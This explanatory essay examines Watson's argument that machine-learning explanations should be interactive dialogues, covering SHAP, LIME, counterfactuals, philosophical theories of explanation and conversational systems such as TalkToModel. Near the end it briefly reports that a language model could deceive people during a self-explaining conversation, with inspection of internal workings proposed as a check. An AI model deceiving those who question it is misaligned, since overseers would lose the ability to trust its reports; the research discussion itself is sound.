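# Explanation as an Interactive Process in Interpretable Machine Learning

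## What does it mean to say that an explanation is a process and not a product?

Interpretable machine learning (IML), which many researchers call explainable AI (XAI), is a set of methods for making the predictions of complex statistical models understandable to people. A machine-learning model takes in facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns a prediction. For example, it may take in a patient's age, blood pressure and test results and return the probability of heart disease. Developers fit the model to past cases, and the most accurate models often combine their inputs through so many fitted numbers that nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular prediction.

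Most IML methods leave the model as it is, run it on chosen inputs, and turn the results into something a person can read, such as a list of scores, a sentence or a chart. This output is a static explanation because the software computes it once and the person cannot ask anything further. Watson (2022) argued in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that the whole field had settled on the wrong form of explanation. In his view, a successful explanation is interactive, which means that it develops over several exchanges and the person's questions determine what comes next.

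In his running example, a model trained on a large body of biomedical data diagnoses a man named Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and he and his general practitioner, Dr. Jill, are both perplexed. The treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous, so Jack wants to be certain before he starts it. When they ask the company that licenses the software why the model made this prediction, the company tells them to accept the diagnosis because the model is very accurate. Most people would find that reply unsatisfactory, because the model could have a good record over thousands of other patients and still be wrong about Jack.

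### What the standard methods would give Jack

IML methods can do better than the company did. Some produce local explanations, which cover a single prediction or a small region of similar cases. Others produce global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour across all possible inputs. Jack needs a local explanation, while a regulator checking what the model relies on in general needs a global one.

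Feature attribution is the most widely used approach. It gives each input a score for how much that input contributed to the prediction. One of the two best-known methods, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, brings in the facts about the case one at a time, and records how far each fact moves the expected prediction. The order can matter, so the score for a fact is its average effect over all possible orders. The scores then add up exactly to the prediction:

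f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction for case x, φ₀ is the average prediction, and each remaining φ is the score of one of the M inputs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. SHAP might add 2 percentage points for age and 4 for blood pressure, and subtract 1 for current medication.

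LIME, the other well-known method, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), produces the same kind of output in a different way. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in this sum form the explanation. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

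The two methods can disagree about the same person. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied both to one patient in a public heart-disease dataset, using the same model. SHAP identified the type of chest pain as the strongest reason for the patient's low predicted risk, with a score of −0.15. LIME gave chest pain only −0.02 and ranked the absence of exercise-induced angina first, at −0.13. Both results may be correct, since SHAP measures a departure from the average patient while LIME approximates the model's behaviour near this patient. But anyone who saw both charts would want to know why they differ, and couldn't find out from the charts alone.

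A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. A program finds such an explanation by searching for the case closest to the real one for which the model returns the desired result. The person learns something they can act on without having to understand how the model works. But a counterfactual may involve a fact the person cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several.

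An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues designed ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because an older global chart, the partial dependence plot, shows only the average of all the curves. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with an input for about half the cases and falls with it for the other half. The average is almost flat, as though the input made no difference, but the individual curves show both trends.

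### The question behind the methods

Watson takes these different methods to be ways to answer the same question of why the model predicted this outcome, and not some alternative, for this input. He reads the question causally, following the philosopher James Woodward. A causal explanation has to describe the facts at least approximately correctly, identify inputs whose actual values are enough to bring about the prediction, and say correctly how the prediction would change if those inputs took some other values. In Jack's case, Dr. Jill could lower the heart rate in a copy of his record, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, heart rate was causally responsible for the prediction.

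Heart rate may still have nothing to do with the disease, and this gap between the model and the world leads to Watson's other criticisms. Watson argues that IML methods leave unclear whether they should be faithful to the model or to the part of the world it describes, and that most give no estimate of how often they are wrong.

Causal questions are nonetheless much easier to settle about a model than about a body or an economy. A finished model usually gives the same output for the same input, and anyone with access can easily rerun it with whatever changes they like. Watson and Floridi had already emphasized this in their 2020 article *The Explanation Game*. It matters for the argument about process because answering a second or third question about a model takes little extra work, so stopping after one answer is a design choice where the owner allows access.

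### From a delivered answer to an exchange

The word "explanation" can refer to an activity or to its result. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes this distinction from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and divides the activity into two processes. The cognitive process is finding the causes of an event and selecting some of them, and the social process is passing that knowledge to somebody else, usually through interaction. Watson is concerned with the social process. The opposite view is easy to find in the technical literature. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, define explaining a prediction as "presenting textual or visual artifacts" that convey how the parts of a case relate to the prediction. By that definition, the explanation is complete once the artifacts have been presented.

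Watson begins his case against this view by observing that explanation methods all compute their output once and for all. Some highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, some produce tables of scores, and others produce real or invented cases for comparison.

People who receive an explanation differ in what they know and what they want. Dr. Jill may be content with an account in terms of gene activity and processes inside cells, because she wants to understand the mechanism of the disease and catch it earlier in future patients. Jack may want an account in terms of more familiar bodily functions, because he wants to treat his own condition, if possible by changing his habits. Watson draws here on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom an explanation always answers somebody's question in some context.

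Watson thinks that a question about a model has no definite meaning until somebody fixes its context, purpose and level of detail. Software could take these into account and still produce static explanations, by recording who is asking and why, then printing one report for doctors and another for patients. Watson denies that this is enough, because an answer may leave the person confused or raise a new question that nobody anticipated. The argument depends most on this point, because if what a person needs next depends on how she took the last answer, no report prepared in advance is sure to contain it.

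Suppose Jack learns that his heart rate received the largest score. He might ask whether a lower reading on another day would have changed the diagnosis. Dr. Jill might ask whether the model would give the same diagnosis to a patient with the same heart rate but different blood results. A longer report could include answers to some of these questions, but not all of them, because even twenty inputs with only two possible values each make more than a million cases.

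Watson concludes that an explanation is better understood as an iterative exchange between at least two agents engaged in a causal inquiry, and refers to the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton for a detailed account of such dialogues. He offers two comparisons. A child who gets an answer asks about the words in it, and keeps asking until the adult loses patience. A scientist who wonders why finches' beaks vary across the Galápagos Islands ends up asking how species evolve. Watson says it would be a vast oversimplification, though a tempting one, to regard *On the Origin of Species* as the explanation sought all along, since people learn best by forming questions and testing answers themselves. But many readers have learned the theory from the finished book without being able to question its author, so the example is better evidence that discovery is a process than that every later learner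 has to repeat it.

Watson and Floridi had earlier described the exchange more exactly, as a game between two cooperating players. Alice wants to know why a model made a certain prediction, and Bob can run the model as often as he likes. Bob builds a simpler model of its behaviour in terms that Alice can follow. Alice asks what would happen if particular inputs were different, and continues until she feels able to answer such questions herself. The game is scored on the error of Bob's simplified model, the error of the model Alice has formed from his answers, and the value of what she has learned for the decision she faces. In this version, the process has a stopping point, and its success can be tested by checking whether Alice can now predict what the model will do in cases near the original one.

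The third score covers a way that an accurate, simple explanation can still fail. In an example from Watson and Floridi, a bank lends only to applicants who are white or wealthy. It turns down a poor black woman and tells her that the reason was her finances. This is true and easy to understand, but it leaves out the fact she would most want to know. If she then asked whether a white applicant with the same finances would have received the loan, a truthful answer would reveal it.

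### The two advantages, and the caveats

Watson claims two advantages for interactive explanations. The first is that they fit the individual, because the exchange follows each person's questions and background beliefs. This is almost true by definition, provided that people know what to ask.

The second is greater trust. Watson writes that a static method produces a set of numbers without making clear where they came from. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same patient may produce different scores, leaving the user with a second black box in addition to the model. Because static methods give everyone the same answer and allow no follow-up, their explanations become "oracular pronouncements" that overstate how much confidence such unstable outputs deserve. An interactive method could let the user investigate anything odd one step at a time, and would either reassure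 them that the model is working properly or help them locate the error. A user who finds an error should trust the prediction less, so greater trust is a benefit only when the model deserves it. Watson cites no experiment in which people who could ask questions judged a model more accurately than people who could not.

He acknowledges that there was little to test. Only a few interactive methods existed, and none had become popular with practitioners. He writes that all of them were less than two years old and that it was too early to judge them. *Synthese* received the article on 6 August 2020, accepted it on 2 November 2021 and published it on 1 March 2022. Several of the methods he lists date from 2019, so his remark about their age describes the field closer to the time of submission than of publication.

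Watson also grants that interactive systems may be slow and unfamiliar, may ask for more input than some users want to give, and may not always be compatible with his other demands. He does not say where the conflict would arise, but his discussion of error rates suggests one place. A program could estimate how reliable a LIME or SHAP score is by recomputing it many times on resampled data, but this would sacrifice much of the speed that makes these methods attractive. The computing time also rises with the number of predictions to explain. Someone waiting for an answer during a conversation would feel that delay more than someone reading a printed report.

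Static outputs remain standard in at least some fields. Six years after Watson submitted his article, Padmanabhan and colleagues still teach SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and ICE curves in their primer for clinical researchers, and mention interactive explanation systems among promising future directions. Primers tend to trail research, but this one is a fair guide to what newcomers in medicine will learn to use.

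## Does a good explanation depend on who is asking?

In arguing for dialogue, Watson takes a side in a dispute much older than machine learning. Some philosophers hold that an explanation is an argument or a model with fixed properties that anyone can check. Others hold that it is an answer to a question, and that nobody can judge the answer without knowing what the person asking wanted to find out.

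A small example helps in comparing the theories. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the rule

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 10. Applicant A wants to know why the lender refused her.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 0 | refused |
| B | 40 | 0 | 20 | approved |
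| C | 70 | 2 | 15 | approved |
| D | 70 | 0 | 35 | approved |

### Explanations as arguments

The philosopher Carl Hempel is the best-known defender of the view that Watson opposes. Salmon recalls in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that Hempel took every explanation to be an argument. In Hempel's deductive-nomological model, the premises are true general laws and true statements of particular facts, and the event to be explained follows from them logically. When the laws are only statistical, the premises make the event highly probable. A Hempel-style explanation of A's refusal would deduce the decision from the lender's rule, her income and her missed payments, and the deduction would be equally valid whoever read it.

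This view still has defenders. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, discusses a 2021 article in which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply Hempel's model to neural networks. They argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. On their account, a list of every weight in an image classifier, together with the image's pixel values, entails the classification and therefore explains it, even if nobody can follow the list.

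Páez replies that Hempel required laws to be general, while the weights of a trained model are particular facts about that one model. He also argues that nobody can understand how the weights relate to the original inputs. His further claim, that nobody can verify which weights produced the output, is weaker, because anyone who has the model's file can read them. But the article by Erasmus and colleagues does show that if an explanation is only an argument of the right form, a document can be a complete explanation even when no reader learns anything from it.

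### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, attacked the view with a story about a tower. Its owner tells a guest that the length of the tower's shadow follows from the tower's height, the sun's course and the laws of trigonometry. The guest could use the same laws to deduce the height from the shadow, but ordinarily that deduction would not explain the height. A housemaid then says that the owner chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace where he had once declared his love. If she is right, the shadow does explain the height. The physics is the same in both cases, so something else must determine whether the shadow explains the height.

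For van Fraassen, this is the context in which somebody asks the question. He describes a why-question by three components:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact the person asks about. X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the person has in mind, including the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person is requesting. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true and every other member of X is false. It counts as an answer only if A stands in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives.

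The same words can therefore express different questions. Somebody who asks why Adam ate the apple may wonder why he didn't refuse it, or why he didn't choose a pear instead. Somebody who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. A may want to know why she was refused rather than approved, or why her result differed from another applicant's. She may also want to know which entries in her record led to the refusal, or what the lender hopes to achieve with such a rule. A list of entries would not answer a question about the lender's aims.

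### How the answer changes with the foil

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, turns the idea of contrast into a test that an answer can pass or fail. He begins with a famine in India. An Indian peasant may explain it by the drought, while a World Health Organization official may point to the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton suggests that they are asking different questions. The drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

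On his account, explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a cause that made the difference, usually a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the comparison case. If A asks why the lender refused her but not B, who has the same income, the answer is her missed payments. If she compares herself with C, who also missed two payments, the answer is her income. Both facts are causes of her low score, but each answers only one of the questions.

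Lipton considers a looser condition from the philosopher David Lewis, which requires only a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative occurred. This condition is too weak, because it would let A's missed payments explain why the lender refused A rather than C, even though C missed just as many. A's missed payments meet the condition because they would not have caused a refusal of C.

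Lipton leaves open what to say when there are several differences. Applicant D, for example, has both a higher income and a better payment record than A. Either would have been enough, since an applicant with only D's income would score 15 and one with only D's record would score 20. If the lender mentions only one, A may wrongly conclude that the other made no difference.

If A asks why she was refused rather than approved, she doesn't need to be compared with another applicant. Counterfactual explanations answer this question by showing that she would have scored exactly 10 with one fewer missed payment or an income of 60,000. SHAP compares her with the average applicant. If the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment, the average score is 15, and SHAP gives −5 to A's income and −10 to her missed payments. She would get the same numbers whether she wanted to be compared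 with B or C.

On Lipton's account, explanation depends on the person because people ask different questions, but once the question is definite, the facts determine the answer. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that even when an expert and a layperson ask the same question, they may need different answers, because the layperson cannot follow the expert's.

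### Can anything explain anything?

If context determines what counts as relevant, a person may be able to make any fact count as an answer by choosing a suitable relation, though not necessarily as a good answer. Suppose A believes in astrology and asks which feature of her star sign led to the refusal. By van Fraassen's definition, "because she is a Scorpio" could then be a direct answer. He accepts that even an answer citing a witch's spell may count as one, because he judges the quality of answers separately.

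Van Fraassen proposes to judge answers by how probable they are, how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and whether a better answer makes them irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her being a woman adds nothing to the explanation of why she was rejected. Given ordinary background knowledge, the star sign would fail these tests too. But van Fraassen says that the part of our background knowledge we should use in the tests also depends on context, and admits that he can say little about how.

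In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he doesn't restrict the relevance relation, he has an "anything goes" theory. If he does, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides agreeing with what we observe, which his empiricism rules out. In *The Pragmatics of explanation*, Cani (2016) replies that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context in van Fraassen's theory.

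Watson can avoid the dilemma, at least for explanations of models. He requires an answer to name something that would change the prediction if it were different. A's star sign is not an input to the lender's rule, so changing it could not alter her score, whatever she believes. Watson can accept this causal requirement as an objective restriction on what can count as a reason, because he has no need to defend van Fraassen's empiricism.

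It is less obvious that Watson can accept it and still agree with van Fraassen. He writes that if van Fraassen is right, no objective criteria are necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation, but he says earlier that every successful answer must meet three causal criteria. The two statements are compatible if the causal criteria are necessary but not sufficient. In that case, the model determines which answers are true, and the person's question determines which of them is worth giving. Räz defends a similar middle position, accepting that context affects what somebody is asking but denying that it can make just any fact an adequate reply.

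### Questions without a contrast

Miller surveyed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes out of very many, and bias can affect which causes they choose. When they explain something to someone, they take account of what the listener seems to know already. Miller's survey did much to bring these ideas into computer science.

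Räz disputes that all explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a model gave a certain prediction may only want to know how the model works, and if it is simple enough, a description of it is a full answer. The lender could show A the rule. She may also ask which data the lender used, without any alternative in mind. If she learns that the lender recorded two missed payments when she had missed only one, she has the explanation she needed, because she would have scored 10 with the correct record.

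The standard reply is that a plain question contains a hidden contrast. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* notes that even the plain question about Adam can be rephrased without apparent change in meaning, and *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the plain and contrastive readings should be equivalent. But Räz has another argument, which doesn't depend on how we read the question. A contrast excludes some answers in advance. If A asks only how her record differs from B's, she takes the lender's rule for granted, even though she may have better grounds to object to the rule than to anything in her record. Software that offers only comparisons between applicants would make that objection harder to find.

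### Walton's dialogue model

Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, focuses on the exchange itself rather than on what makes an answer fit a question. He defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to the other. In his account, an explanation helps the listener understand something they already accept, whereas an argument gives them reasons to believe something they doubt.

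By this distinction, A wants an explanation, because she knows that the lender refused her. Jack, the patient in Watson's example, doubts that he has the disease, so he also needs an argument that the diagnosis is correct.

In Walton's main example, an office worker, Arlene, shows a newcomer, Bob, how to use the photocopier. Bob has used such machines before but doesn't know this one. He asks how to print on both sides of the page when the originals are one-sided, and she tells him the steps. She can leave out most of what the manual says because she can tell from his question what he doesn't know.

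Walton connects this with older research on expert systems, programs that solve problems with knowledge taken from specialists. Some could give what he calls a trace explanation, which shows the chain of inferences behind a conclusion, or a strategic explanation, which describes the system's general approach to a problem. In a deep explanation, the system works out what the user does and does not know, and answers accordingly. Watson says current IML methods provide trace or strategic explanations at best.

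In a later version of the theory, Walton gives the dialogue an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage, with rules for which moves each party may make and what must follow them. In the closing stage, the parties switch to an examination dialogue, in which questions test whether the listener has understood. Walton doesn't rely on the listener's impression, because people often feel sure they understand something when they don't. The lender might ask A what would happen if she earned 60,000 and still had two missed payments. If she works out that she would only just be approved, she has understood the rule.

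Watson says he is more interested in the explanation stage of Walton's dialogue, where the parties explore the system together. But the test in the closing stage separates a successful exchange from one that merely leaves the listener satisfied, so a designer who builds only the explanation stage loses this safeguard against false confidence.

### Could a long report do the same work?

Suppose the lender sends A a long letter. It gives the rule, her recorded data, her score, comparisons with B and C, the smallest changes that would have led to approval, and the lender's reason for penalising missed payments. The letter covers several contrast classes and more than one relevance relation, and it satisfies Lipton's condition for each comparison. Van Fraassen and Lipton show that different people need different answers, but one document can contain many of them, so their theories give no reason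 to prefer a conversation to a sufficiently full letter.

Räz strengthens this objection in one respect. He observes that a complete account of how a model treats every input already implies what would have happened with any other input, so people who can grasp the complete account don't need separate answers about each case. The lender's rule fits on one line, so A could work out any such case herself.

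Nobody can grasp the complete account of a complicated model. Räz also denies that the full history of a prediction, including all the training data and every training step, would be an explanation, because it would overwhelm any reader. He considers giving laypeople a simplified sketch, along with an expert's guidance on where it departs from the full account. The guidance would depend on each person's goals, so it would take more work than one sketch for everybody. He comes close to recommending a dialogue, though a good index might also help people find the relevant part of a long report.

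Páez's position shows that one can be a pragmatist about explainable AI without favouring dialogue. He prefers to talk about understanding rather than explanation, and he thinks people understand a system when they can use what they know about it successfully, for example to repair it or to predict how it would respond to a change. He thinks people can gain this ability in many ways and that there is no single measure of it. The aids to understanding he mentions include maps, graphs and diagrams, which are all static. Páez also complains that pragmatic theories tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" rather than how they ought to use it. Similarly, Miller's finding that people usually explain things in conversation doesn't show that they understand a model better that way.

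That leaves Watson's claim that answers raise questions nobody foresaw. Some of these questions are less of a problem for the letter than they seem. A may ask whether a payment that arrived three days late counts as missed, or why one missed payment lowers the score as much as 20,000 of income raises it. The first letter may not include the answers, but the lender can add them after a hundred applicants have asked. If she asks about an income and payment record that the letter doesn't mention, she can get the score from a web page that calculates it.

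A misunderstanding is harder to deal with in advance. Suppose A reads that the lender approved B because B had no missed payments, and concludes that income doesn't matter. She takes a job that pays 30,000 and applies again when her record shows only one missed payment. She scores 5, and the lender refuses her again, even though the letter contained the rule and every sentence in it was true. If she had mentioned her plan to someone who knew the rule, that person could have corrected her at once.

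A good explanation also depends on who is asking when the question rests on a mistake. Van Fraassen notes that the proper response is to deny the mistaken assumption. If A wants to know why the lender approved a neighbour with the same record, but the lender refused the neighbour too, she needs a correction. The lender can't give one without knowing what she believes.

The argument for dialogue is therefore strongest when misunderstandings vary and there are few earlier cases, as with Jack's rare disease. It is weaker for a lender who has heard the same questions from thousands of applicants. An experiment that compares a report with a dialogue of the same content can test whether the form of delivery matters, but it leaves out the unforeseen questions that Watson's argument depends on.

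## How do systems that answer follow-up questions work?

To answer an unforeseen question, a system has to compute something after the person asks it. Designers have done this in three ways. Some methods let the person's choices change the explanation. Others let the person converse with software that selects which standard explanation method to run, such as SHAP or LIME. When the model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people can also ask the model why it gave an answer.

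### Explanations shaped by the person's choices

Watson thought interactive methods had advanced most in algorithmic recourse, the branch of IML that advises people how to change an unfavourable outcome. The person first tells the program which facts they can change, and the program then searches for a counterfactual only among those changes. For example, if Applicant A says she can't raise her income, the program reports only that one fewer missed payment would have been enough.

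Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations (MUSE), which Himabindu Lakkaraju and others published in 2019 with medicine in mind, describes a model's behaviour in a short set of if-then rules. The user names the features that interest her, and the program looks for the best such set using those features. A doctor who names age and smoking, for instance, would get rules that show how the model treats older smokers and younger non-smokers.

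LIMEtree, which Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach developed in 2020, makes altered copies of a case, as LIME does. It then fits a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to the model's predictions for those copies, whereas LIME fits a weighted sum. The person can follow one branch to see which conditions led to the prediction, or compare two branches to see what would have changed it.

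Watson gives practical reasons why few people used these methods. Most recourse programs had no graphical interface, and Sokol and Flach had not released LIMEtree's code when he wrote. MUSE was not much more popular. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who used explanation tools. One vaguely remembered MUSE as the only method for explaining subgroups, and thought the area needed a lot more work. The later conversational systems described below use neither MUSE nor LIMEtree, but several still search for counterfactuals with DiCE, a program that returns a varied set so that people can ignore the ones they can't act on.

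### Rules for an explanatory conversation

Watson's complaint that researchers neglected dialogue applies to IML but not to older work on expert systems. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1988 report on why such systems need a model of what the user knows. Alison Cawsey's EDGE system, described in 1993, updated its model of the user during the conversation. Those programs had an easier task because they reasoned with rules that people had written and could display the relevant ones, whereas a fitted model has no such rules.

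To learn how people explain things to each other, Madumal and colleagues labelled each move in 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. From these they derived a protocol that specifies which move may follow which. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The other person may then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, which resumes when the argument ends.

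The protocol was tested with 14 people who played *Ticket to Ride*, a railway-building game, on a computer. A software assistant predicted the opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking, and a hidden person typed the assistant's messages to the player. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five did not because moves overlapped, as when a player began an argument before the previous exchange had finished.

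The hidden person was following the protocol, so the test could only show whether the players' moves would also fit it. The test did not measure whether the players understood the predictions. The protocol also lacks the examination stage of Walton's dialogue model and treats the listener's acknowledgement as the sign of understanding.

### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system that lets people ask questions about a model in ordinary English. It works with models that classify cases, such as patients or loan applicants, from a table of data.

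A language model translates the user's question into a short program. The programming language has 24 operations. For example, "filter" selects a group of cases, "change" alters an input, "predict" runs the model being explained, and "explain" computes feature attributions. The software blocks any symbol that would break the language's grammar, so the program always runs, though it may be the wrong one for the question. To train the language model on a new dataset, the system generates 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and programs by filling in question templates.

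An execution engine then runs the program. If the user wants feature attributions, the engine computes them with LIME at four different settings and with a version of SHAP, and keeps the most faithful result. To measure faithfulness, it adds small random amounts to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise in the top k features)|

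Faithfulness = Fudge(1) + Fudge(2) + … + Fudge(K)

Here f(x) is the prediction for case x, and K is half the number of features, rounded down. Each average covers 10,000 random draws. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, disturbing the ones at the top should change the prediction most. When two explanations score almost the same, the engine chooses the one that changes less when the inputs change slightly.

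Letting the system choose the method spares people a choice that many don't want. Of the 26 practitioners Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed, 17 thought the system should decide which method to run. But the method affects which question gets answered, since only SHAP compares the patient with the average patient. The faithfulness test makes small changes to the patient's data, so it may favour LIME even when the user wanted a comparison with the average patient. She can ask for SHAP by name, but only if she knows how the two methods differ.

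Finally, TalkToModel inserts the results into sentences that its designers wrote in advance, which prevents the language model from inventing a number. The user can also refer back to earlier turns, because two further operations retrieve the last group she selected and the last thing she asked for.

In the published conversation about diabetes, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. TalkToModel selects these patients, runs the model, adds 10 to each BMI and runs the model again. It replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group, and for 69.9% after the change. The user then asks how important BMI is for the over-30 group, and TalkToModel replies that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, where 1 is the most important. When the user asks which two features matter more "for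 these people", the system retrieves the group from the earlier turns and names glucose and the pedigree function, a score based on family history.

Slack and colleagues tested the translator on questions that crowd workers had reworded, and counted a translation as correct only if the whole program matched. The best version got 76.8% right on the diabetes data, 66.4% on data about reoffending and 63.5% on credit data. For programs whose structure was not in the training data, its accuracy was between 24.1% and 51.2%. A user who asked an unexpected kind of question was therefore likely to get an answer to a different question.

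### From trained translators to tool calls

By 2025, general-purpose language models could translate questions into function calls without special training. The developer gives the language model a list of functions and describes what each one does and which inputs it needs. The language model reads the question and the earlier conversation, then returns the name of a function and the input values for it. Developers call this tool calling.

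*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's translator and ready-made sentences with a small tool-calling language model but kept its explanation methods. The system has 11 functions for questions such as why, why not, what if and how to get a different result. If a question leaves something out, the language model looks for it in the earlier conversation and, if it isn't there, asks the user. The model picked the right function for 86% of 462 standalone questions and for 96% of 31 questions from longer conversations about heart-rate prediction.

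In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on questions about a building's energy use. The best model chose exactly the right function calls 94% of the time, while two of the others did so 74% to 79% of the time. The paper presents its 94% as an advance on TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems were tested on different questions. Nguyen and colleagues' figures are even harder to compare, because they measure only whether the model chose the right function. Still, neither group had to write a grammar or train a translator for each new dataset, which is a large practical gain.

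A designer also has to decide which part of the system writes the answer. In SimXAI, the language model receives the result and paraphrases it. Its answers matched the result 93.6% of the time in one test and 91.5% in another.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a version of the Explainability Assistant that rules out this kind of mistake. The language model chooses the functions and writes a sentence about what it will do. The system then runs the functions and displays the results through fixed templates, without sending them back to the language model. This also keeps patient records away from the outside company that runs the language model.

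The drawback is that the language model has no record of what the user has just read. If a chart ranks chest pain first and a doctor asks, "Why does that one matter so much?", the language model has a record of requesting a ranking, but not of which feature came first. The doctor can name the feature and ask again, but Watson wanted a dialogue specifically for questions about the last answer.

These systems also answer the user's questions without checking what she concludes from the answers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) is an exception, since it uses conversation to correct the user's conclusions when they go beyond an explanation's scope.

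### Language models that explain themselves

Tool calling also works when the model under study is a language model. With *KnowThyself*, a system by Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), a user can upload a language model and ask how it treats the word "she" in a sentence. A second language model writes a sentence if the user hasn't supplied one. The system sends the sentence to a tool that charts how strongly the uploaded model connects "she" with the other words, and the second model describes the chart.

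Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model under study should do the explaining. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* defines agentic interpretability by three features. The model helps proactively, for example by offering a clarification nobody requested. The explanation develops over many turns. The model also forms a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user forms a better picture of the model. The model's picture of the user may be just the conversation so far or an explicit record that the system updates.

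Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher. Earlier research had taught grandmasters new chess concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk, notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. Researchers could check whether the teaching had worked by testing whether the player can recognize the concept in new positions.

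Such a system could help with misunderstandings that the person doesn't notice, such as Applicant A's belief that income doesn't matter. TalkToModel would answer her question about Applicant B and wait for the next one, while a good teacher would ask what she planned to do and correct her mistake. Kim and colleagues give a reason to build such a system, but they offer only hypothetical examples and report no system or experiment to show that it would work.

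The proposal also relies on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability may not suit a model that successfully deceives people, because a conversation may miss important behaviour. They add that, even without deception, a model's picture of the user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. They think methods that examine the model's internal workings may be better suited to high-stakes safety work.

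They do suggest that researchers could combine the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internal workings, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes the researchers can see. Evidence of deception would still come from the inspection, but the conversation would give the researchers claims to check.

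### Records and repeatability

A SHAP chart looks the same to everyone, so a doctor, a patient and a regulator can all examine it and argue about it. A conversation doesn't automatically leave a shared record like this. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, which people can check and improve. That would help the participants, but the model could repeat its mistakes in the summary or leave them out, so an outside reviewer would also need the full transcript. Systems that call separate tools are easier to review, because a log of the function calls shows what the software computed, and a reviewer with access to the model and data can run the same functions again.

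The result of a conversation also depends on the path it takes. People ask different questions, and Kim and colleagues note that small changes in wording can considerably alter a language model's answer. They accept that this makes it very hard to run controlled comparisons and reproduce results, and suggest replacing human users with other language models for quick, cheap tests during development.

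Interactive explanations are meant to vary somewhat from person to person, but this can leave people unequally informed. Suppose two refused applicants both have A's record. One asks about income and learns that she needs 60,000. The other asks about payments and learns that one fewer missed payment would be enough, so she may only have to wait until an old one drops off her record. Both answers are true, but the second applicant has learned about a much easier route. A standard letter with both facts would have treated them equally. A designer could do the same by starting every conversation with a fixed set of facts.

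### Does a fluent answer describe the computation?

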